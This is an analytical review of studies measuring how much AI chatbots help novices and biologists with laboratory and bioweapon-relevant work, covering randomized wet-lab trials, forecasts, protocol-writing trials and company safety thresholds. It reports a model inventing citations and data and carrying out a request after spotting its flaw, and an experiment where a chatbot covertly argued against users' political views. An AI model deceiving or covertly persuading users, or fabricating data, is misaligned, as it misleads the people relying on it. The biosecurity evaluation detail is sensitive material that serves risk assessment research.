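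The figures for virus production have another weakness. Participants could attempt that task only after succeeding at cell culture, so more people in the AI group were eligible to try. Among those eligible, 26% succeeded with AI and 21% without, a smaller gap than the one in the table. Participants also chose which tasks to spend time on, and the team released some tasks later than others. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but it cannot separate AI's effect on how well people did a task from its effect on how they came to attempt it.

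Success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task or requesting the right materials. More people completed each step in the AI group than in the other group, except for the last step of molecular cloning.

This score is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that starts with a lead will often keep it through the later steps. Under a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence of some help, especially at the beginning, when people had to find out what to do. It's less clear how much this matters for risk, because an unfinished virus does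 no harm, though some of those who got further might have finished with more time.

### Pooling the five tasks

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one model to get a more precise estimate. Participants passed individual tasks 279 times, which gives far more information than nine complete successes.

The team combined the five tasks using a method called partial pooling. They estimated an effect for each task but assumed that the effects are related, so each estimate moves some way towards the average of all five. The estimate for a task with few successes moves further, because its own data are less informative. Simply adding up the successes would have let pipetting, which most people passed, dominate the result, while analysing each task separately would have left every estimate noisy. The statistical model also estimates each participant's general skill. Without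 this, a talented person who passed all five tasks would count as five separate pieces of evidence for the group they happened to be in.

For a typical task of this kind, the estimated uplift ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

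For the core tasks, pooling raised the lower limit of the range from 0.24 to 0.69 but reduced the upper limit only from 2.62 to 2.35. This makes it much less plausible that AI seriously hindered people, which few had worried about, but only slightly lowers the most that AI could plausibly have helped.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the team chose it after seeing the data. Researchers who try several analyses can, even in good faith, settle on the one that looks most interesting, and an interval calculated for that one does not account for the others. To guard against this, the team fitted four models, published all the results, and chose between the models by how well each predicted data it had not seen, not by how much uplift it found. The average effect was similar in all four. But the chosen model predicted only slightly better than one that treated the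 tasks as unrelated, so the data give little support to the assumption that makes pooling useful. A good result on cell culture should raise the estimate for cloning only if help with one task predicts help with the other. The figure of 1.42 is the trial's best single guess, and a new trial would have to confirm it.

### What people had expected

The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect. The planners expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, based on simulations that used pilot work. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result.

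The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of the two |
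|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, though they warn that the differences between groups are noisy. This is true of the success rates. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do in eight weeks, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two medians imply the smallest uplift, a ratio of 1.3, which is almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. Anyone who mainly wants to know what AI adds could reasonably score the virologists higher. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.)

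The planners overestimated the control group's success on only two tasks. They expected 53% to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. For molecular cloning they expected 58.5% and got 18%, and for virus production they expected 42% and got 12%. With so few successes, the trial had much less power than intended. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the control group's actual rate, doubling the odds means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

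A repeat with the same tasks would need roughly 350 people per group, more than four times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Longer trials or somewhat easier tasks would be more practical. Cell culture was easier, with success rates above 50%, and its interval was much narrower than the one for the core tasks together, even though the participants were the same.

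The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least a trillion dollars of damage. After they learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A small change makes sense, because the trial covers only one of many conditions for such an outbreak and was too small to exclude a moderate effect. The forecasters said their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of participants in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

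### What the trial left out

The trial's conditions differed from those of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials, and the team had simplified some of the work, particularly the cloning. Participants also did the tasks as separate exercises instead of completing one continuous project. A novice working alone would therefore probably have a lower chance of success than the trial suggests, with or without AI.

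However, a determined person could work for longer than 156 hours. The trial barred participants from studying the subject at home, asking anyone for advice or using specialised AI tools for biology. These restrictions could hide uplift if the benefits of AI build up over months. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, funded the trial. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the team consulted its funders about parts of the design. A finding of little uplift is convenient for AI companies, but the blinding and the published analysis code make it hard to see how they could have influenced the result. The most likely way would be through the choice of tasks, but experts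 outside the industry expected those tasks to show a large effect.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller pilot study that had the opposite problem with difficulty. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet.

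On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in favor of the AI group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After those who had failed tried a second time, the totals were four with AI and three without. The researchers had defined success as a laboratory test detecting the intended protein, and by that standard three people succeeded with AI and two without.

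The second attempts also do not measure what people can do alone, because an expert gave brief guidance to anyone who was stuck. The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In preliminary sessions, they had tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting it to suit beginners. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to text, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but some people then lost time reading overly long answers.

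The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can finish, so that any uplift will stand out. This works if AI enables many people to finish who otherwise would have failed. In the Active Site trial it didn't, so almost nobody in either group finished, and the researchers learned little about effects of moderate size. The team's better recommendation is to split the procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous part.

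### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, or about 12,000 dollars per participant. Luca Righetti of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the trial's senior authors and argues that this is less expensive than it sounds. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about 0.4 million dollars and LAB-Bench 2.9 million. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model for very little, whereas a trial needs new participants. But Righetti points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks within months, after which those benchmarks no longer help to rule out danger. He thinks the main constraint is the shortage of people who can run such a trial. This one took a team of four more than a year.

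The time such a trial takes is a harder problem, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while this trial was running. The team added new models as they became available, but participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Newer models have since scored well above o3, one of the models in the trial, on the Virology Capabilities Test.

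Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. Companies would rely on the benchmarks between trials. He accepts that this is reasonable only when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial gives a worrying result. Companies can't do this with an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come before release. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, since good ones take months to develop.

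### Later laboratory evidence

No completed laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to be public yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still used the 153-person trial as its evidence on how much AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated in 2026, with a median prediction of 7% for the AI group, rising to 11% by 2030. These predictions may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

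The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This does not contradict the Active Site result, in which some novices succeeded with AI and some succeeded without it. A claim about uplift needs the success rates of both groups.

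Active Site intends to repeat its trial. It is also considering other areas, including expert uplift, biological design tools and AI-directed laboratory automation, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a profile written for prospective research fellows. AI developers are starting trials of their own. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes laboratory trials for more capable models as in their "early stages". Reflection tested Beam itself only with a small written exercise, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Those using Beam scored 0.4 on average, and those using a rival model, Kimi K3, scored 6.6. This suggests that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers. The exercise cannot show how much either model helps, because it had no group working without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

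## Why the laboratory result differed from the test scores

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on a test of practical questions in their own specialities. Yet in a trial, novices who had o3 and similar models for eight weeks completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. These results are compatible because the test compares a model with experts, while the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who don't. The trial was also so small that it could have missed a doubling of the success rate. But forecasters who knew the test scores had expected a clear benefit that did not appear, so it seems that much of the models' knowledge did not help novices complete the tasks.

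Researchers have offered several explanations. Novices may lack hands-on skill that a chatbot can't put into words. The models may have given wrong advice. The users may not have known how to get a good answer or recognise one. The benchmarks may also have overstated how useful the models are to beginners, because experts wrote the questions in experts' language. All of these could be partly true, but it matters which is most important, because a better model could correct wrong advice within months, whereas novices might lack manual skill for much longer.

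### Wrong advice before the bench work began

The most direct evidence comes from the participants' conversations with the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND analysed those transcripts and used the trial's records to reconstruct what each person had done and when. They looked closely at one part of the molecular cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them before starting at the bench. The choice required only the sequences and a computer, so a chatbot should have been especially useful.

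Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the trial team originally counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task. It looked as if 44 people had requested the right materials and then failed at the lab work, which would make lack of practical skill the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination and four had used the right combination with the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

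| AI group, molecular cloning | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Counted as having a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The same 12 people succeeded in both columns, and only the denominator differs, so the rise from 21% to 41% does not estimate what better advice would have achieved. People who found a workable plan were probably more able or more careful than the rest, and those qualities also help in laboratory work. In the cell culture task, for example, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of success.

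If none of the other 27 people would have succeeded even with a workable plan, the true success rate at the bench for all 56 would still be 21%. If they were as capable as the 29, it would be 41%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, though Rodriguez and colleagues say only that it "could be as high as 41%".

Counting only last attempts may also raise the figure. Someone who started with a workable plan, failed in the lab and then switched to a wrong plan would count as having chosen wrongly. The sample is also small, so a result of 12 out of 29 has a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 59%.

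Bench work would have remained a serious obstacle even if all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, because 17 of the 29 who did have one did not finish. At the same 41% success rate, about 25 of the 60 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group, an uplift ratio of about 1.75. This would have been a substantial effect, but the trial's planners had expected 85.5% of the AI group to succeed.

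It is also unclear how many of the wrong choices the models caused. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request sooner than people without it, but they arrived at a correct request at about the same rate. The models apparently helped people act sooner but not choose better. However, the recount covers only people with AI, so it doesn't show how often people without AI made the same mistakes. Some of the 31 people without a workable plan might have failed at this step even without a chatbot.

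The recount weakens one of the trial's stronger signs that AI helped. Requesting the correct materials was one of many steps that more people in the AI group completed. If a request could count as correct while including wrong pieces, the AI group's lead on that step is weak evidence that people understood what to do.

The pattern across tasks also suggests that the AI gave wrong advice. The AI group was about 14 percentage points ahead in cell culture and three points behind in molecular cloning. The planners had expected AI to help least with cell culture, raising success from 53% to 58%, and most with cloning, raising it from 58.5% to 85.5%. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, so a lack of hands-on skill should have limited the benefit of AI there at least as much as in cloning. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this evidence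 is weak.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they expect that trials with more advanced models may find more uplift. That expectation is reasonable, but the finding is about what the models can do. It does not show that novices would follow the better advice, or that they would succeed in the laboratory if they did.

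### How much practical skill a novice needs

Some commentators took the trial's result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse by amateurs. Hong and colleagues are more cautious, but they give tacit knowledge some role. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique more easily from a demonstration than from text. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial for general readers, compares high benchmark scores to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

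The YouTube result is weaker evidence against chatbots than it seems, because participants who found chatbots most helpful could split their votes among models from three companies. YouTube was a single option, so it could have ranked above every individual model even if more participants preferred chatbots overall.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay by SecureBio scientists, makes the opposing case. It argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing an undocumented failure, and so treat several obstacles of very different sizes as one large one. The essay estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes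 months to years, and diagnosing new kinds of failure takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for this last sort of expert judgement can be a real barrier. But they argue that such judgement is often unnecessary, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and that many people have these skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some of them still in high school, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

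The best defense of the trial is that most of those students had teachers, tested procedures and colleagues to ask, while its participants did not and a lone attacker might not. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the three core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory. Most people failed even among the 29 who had a workable cloning plan. Someone working alone can still get stuck on a skill that is easy to learn in a class, especially if the project requires several such skills in a row.

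SecureBio's side can also reasonably reply that 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or a chatbot, although students traditionally learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues accept that this result challenges the assumption that such skills are hard to learn alone. More time would probably have helped as well. The control group reached a 50% success rate at cell culture only by about day 45, little more than a week before the trial ended. The AI group reached it by about day 31.

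The trial's 156 hours amount to roughly four weeks of full-time work, near the short end of Jia and colleagues' estimates for many of the skills. The low completion rates are therefore consistent with their view that having to learn basic skills only delays novices, but equally consistent with a barrier that would persist for months. The high success rate in cell culture makes the first interpretation more likely for basic manual skills. It is harder to tell which interpretation is right for cloning and virus production, because people can fail through clumsiness, a bad plan or a problem they don't know how to diagnose.

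The deeper disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project would require. The trial cannot settle that question because it used a harmless virus that, according to Active Site, is generally easier to make than influenza. SecureBio's essay and the transcript analysis are not fully independent, since Nelly Mak helped write both.

### Getting good answers and recognising them

A model's knowledge is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete, or know which follow-up question would expose the problem. Zhang and colleagues' earlier study of written biology questions supports this, because models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. Those novices were given clear questions, while participants in the laboratory also had to work out what the question was.

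People in the trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models and others used up to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). According to the trial's data, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might be the easiest way for a beginner to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. The true share may be lower, because this figure leaves out images given to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. It is also unclear how much not uploading images mattered, and Righetti thinks more data is needed to know whether uploading them helps.

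Heavier use did not predict success, but the evidence for this is weak. The team tested the relationship only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploaded images, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). The data are therefore compatible with heavy users having either more than twice the odds of success or lower odds than light users.

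Comparing heavy and light users has a further problem: access to the models was assigned at random, but how much people used them was not. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose first attempt goes well. Heavy use could therefore be a sign of trouble, which would make any real benefit from asking more questions hard to see. Hong and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and success, but these numbers can't support that conclusion.

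Previous experience with chatbots made no clear difference to how much people gained from AI. If poor technique had been the main problem, experienced users should have gained more than inexperienced ones. They were estimated to gain slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because of this, and because people rated their own experience, the result is only weak evidence against the idea that users mainly needed more practice.

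Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the tasks do not seem to have become harder for one group than for the other. Hong and colleagues attribute the change in opinion to the models' limitations. That fits the wrong advice in the transcripts, but participants may also have been disappointed with the answers because they asked poor questions.

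How much the quality of a user's questions matters depends partly on the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. Suppose a novice asks which pieces of DNA to use but forgets to say what the finished product should be. One model guesses, and the novice wastes a week, while another asks for the missing information and then answers correctly. The novice is equally unskilled in both cases, so blaming the first failure on the user alone would be misleading. Uplift could therefore increase with the next generation of models even if people get no better at using them.

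### Benchmarks that assume an expert

People who write benchmark questions usually know the field well. They use the correct technical terms and include the relevant details, with few irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers still use the scores to predict how useful a model will be to beginners. An expert can ask a precise question, reject a bad suggestion and fit a good one into work already under way. This may explain why other studies have found AI systems helpful to trained scientists.

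The difference between experts' and novices' questions explains less about the cloning step that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, because participants had the sequences in digital form and could give them to the model, much as a benchmark would. Hong and colleagues had chosen the three companies' models partly for their results on a benchmark of cloning problems, yet the models still often gave wrong advice. A model could evidently score well compared with others and still be too unreliable for a novice, who could not spot its errors and might spend days acting on them. One such error can make every later step in the laboratory useless, though a benchmark would deduct only one mark for it.

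### What a trial result can predict

In his essay for METR, Righetti argues that a trial like this one jointly measures the most the model can do and how well participants can use it. Little uplift could mean that the model is weak, that participants have not yet learned to use it well, or both. If people learn slowly, or other developers later build useful tools around the model, the trial will have underestimated what the model makes possible.

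Righetti says nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real effects. Some of its conditions, such as the ready-made laboratory, were more generous than an attacker could expect, and others, such as the ban on studying at home, were more restrictive. He still thinks the trial showed that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

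Research on political persuasion gives an example of a large overestimate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

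The open conversation shifted support for a basic income by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, before it could fade, and because 40% of the covert group never encountered the message. But adjusting for people who did not receive the intended argument only doubled the covert effect, to less than a fifth of the open one. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument. An experiment that guarantees a sustained argument can therefore give a very misleading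 picture of ordinary use.

The same correction does not apply directly to biology. Most chatbot users are not looking for a political argument, but the trial's participants wanted help and could ask for it throughout every session, as someone planning an attack could. For most of them, too little contact with the model was not the main problem. The trial is more likely to have underestimated how much the same models would help a determined person with months to practise and a working laboratory.

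## Trials with trained biologists, and how developers use them

The laboratory trial and the study of written biology questions both tested novices. Critics argue that uplift for experts matters more. A trained biologist has fewer gaps for a model to fill, so a little help may be enough to complete a project that would otherwise have failed. An expert is also more likely to recognise a wrong answer before spending weeks on it. If so, experts will benefit from each new model sooner than novices, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will be late to learn that its models help experts.

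History gives this argument some support. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. But novices in those years had no chatbot to ask, so we would expect them to be absent from the record whether or not AI is about to change that.

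The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 such people without a biology PhD and, on average, 0.2 with one, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. At that ratio, AI would add as many successful attacks by raising each novice's chance of success by 0.007 percentage points as by raising each expert's by ten points.

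No trial could detect a gain that small. The 95% interval in the 153-person laboratory trial was almost 17 points wide. The argument from numbers depends on a quantity that nobody can measure directly, and it fails if novices' real gain is zero, as it would be if one necessary step stayed out of their reach. It also leaves out people who have more training than novices but no PhD. The United States awards about 131,500 biology degrees a year, so a decade's graduates would outnumber those 200,000 PhDs by more than six to one, and they need much less help than novices. This middle group seems to me the most worrying of the three, and hardly anyone has studied it.

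### The experiments of 2024

In an early OpenAI study of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and some with the model as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts gained 0.88 points from the model and the students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Critics of novice trials would predict a larger gain for experts. RAND's comparison of teams planning fictional attacks also found no significant effect. Its participants had trouble with the models' refusals, a problem that OpenAI reduced by using a research version with weaker safeguards. OpenAI later ran a similar test of GPT-4o with experts and novices and rated the model's biological risk as low.

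Some developers have since begun asking participants for a complete protocol instead of answers to separate questions, and they count the errors that would make it fail. The newer trials are also much smaller.

### Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed results come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no expertise in biological weapons to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours of working time. The scoring scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

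| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two protocols had at least four. The trial therefore measured an improvement in protocols that would still have failed. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

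A secondary account of the trial gives average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without AI, for 33 participants. Only 28 of these were people; the other five were runs in which the model worked alone. The text of the system card reports critical failures instead of these scores, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives scores from the card's graph, ranging from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the model alone. There were two control groups, the new one and the 11 people from the Opus 4.5 trial, which may explain why the two sources give different control scores.

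If it does, the uplift ratio depends heavily on the choice of control group. The ratio for Mythos Preview would be 1.7 against one group and 2.4 against the other, and the two groups would differ from each other by a factor of almost 1.4, though neither had AI. The same secondary account gives a ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5, a figure that does not appear in the text of the Mythos Preview card. Comparing 1.97 with 1.7 would suggest that the older model helped more, although its users made more critical errors. In the table, Opus 4.6 has a worse average than Opus 4.5, perhaps because its users had three days to fit in their 16 hours and the earlier group had four, or perhaps by chance.

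The model working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it. Each of its five runs scored at least as high as the median biologist, so most of these biologists added little to the model's work, much like the novices who answered exam questions with AI. This is some evidence against the claim that experts catch a model's mistakes. However, a doctorate in biology does not make someone an expert in this kind of virology, and the best human protocol had fewer critical failures than any of the five runs.

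In a second exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a fictional catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. The experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. When a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it without questioning it. All ten participants had the model, so there was no control group.

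Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insight that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, which means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Most of the specialists reached a plan they thought had only narrow gaps. But Anthropic thinks such people could find a credible plan without AI, so their success is not evidence of uplift. The ratings are only the specialists' opinions of how much the model helped.

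Several of them independently remarked that the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, which seems to contradict the case for worrying about experts first. One cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. A later finding supports this caution. Anthropic reports in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

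### Generalists against specialists

In June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Five teams, each with a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a heavy user of language models, tried to plan a biological catastrophe with the model. Anthropic reports that the teams found it moderately to highly helpful at most steps, but that every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic doesn't describe any team that worked without AI. In a parallel chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and a control group of three used only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" in that trial but gives no scores.

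Reviewers found similar faults in both fields. The model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it invented some citations and data. It also gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. Outside reviewers in biology also saw it identify a flaw in a request and then carry it out anyway. Anthropic expects better software and prompting to reduce some of these faults, such as the invented data, so they are not a dependable barrier to misuse.

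In a defensive task, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

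With six teams, however, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if expertise made no difference. The experiment also had no teams without AI, so it cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell specialists' submissions from generalists', and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure.

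Similar results from two exercises are stronger evidence than a result from one, but 11 teams in total were too few to rule out a fair-sized advantage for specialists. The exercises suggest that a model may help trained people most when they work just outside their own speciality. A debate about experts and novices can easily miss that kind of uplift, because these participants are both experts and novices.

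### What counts as significant help

Companies use safety frameworks to turn such results into decisions. These frameworks define levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's wording, as Vaccaro and colleagues quote it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done without the model. Neither phrase includes a number, whereas Amazon required a gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale.

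Anthropic does set numbers for individual tests. Mythos Preview reached three of the four below.

| Test | Level that Anthropic treats as notable | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of uplift, 0 to 4 | Median of at least 2 | 2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 22.1%, the expert average | 57.4% |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model alone | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
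| Protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 |

The model did not pass one test, the only one that compared people with and without AI. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident either way and applied the safeguards. It had also applied them to Claude Opus 4 a year earlier because it could not rule out the level of uplift covered by its policy, according to a summary of that model's *System card*. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic treated a model with strong general performance as above the lower threshold unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary.

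Precaution is sensible because a trial with a control group of six could never show that a model is safe, and blocking some legitimate questions does much less harm than missing a real danger. But once a company assumes uplift by default, a new trial is unlikely to change its decision, and it has less reason to run a good one. Anthropic acknowledges that, for this reason, it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. It placed Claude Opus 5 between its two thresholds after judging that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

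The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could be far worse than known ones, and its definition has changed. In April it covered a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already applied to many models because they make people more productive. By June, the model had to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new definition is clearer but harder to meet. A model that made a capable team twice as fast without replacing such a specialist could now fall below the threshold.

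Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was near this threshold but below it, mainly because the model was weak at original ideas and strategic judgement. Even so, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances of success, so it added restrictions that the threshold did not require. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the public version launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic also conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing it.

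These judgements depend on very few people. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls below the higher threshold, but says the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although outsiders had examined a similar version of the model for other risks.

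### Why results from different companies don't compare

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "High" in biology and chemistry, the lower of its two capability levels, according to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. In cybersecurity, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the higher level, "Critical", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The biology rating isn't enough to tell whether Astra helps a biologist more or less than Mythos 5 does, and outside testing of OpenAI's models doesn't settle this either. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol using benchmarks and its own scientists' impressions of a version without safeguards, and neither method compares people who have the model with people who don't.

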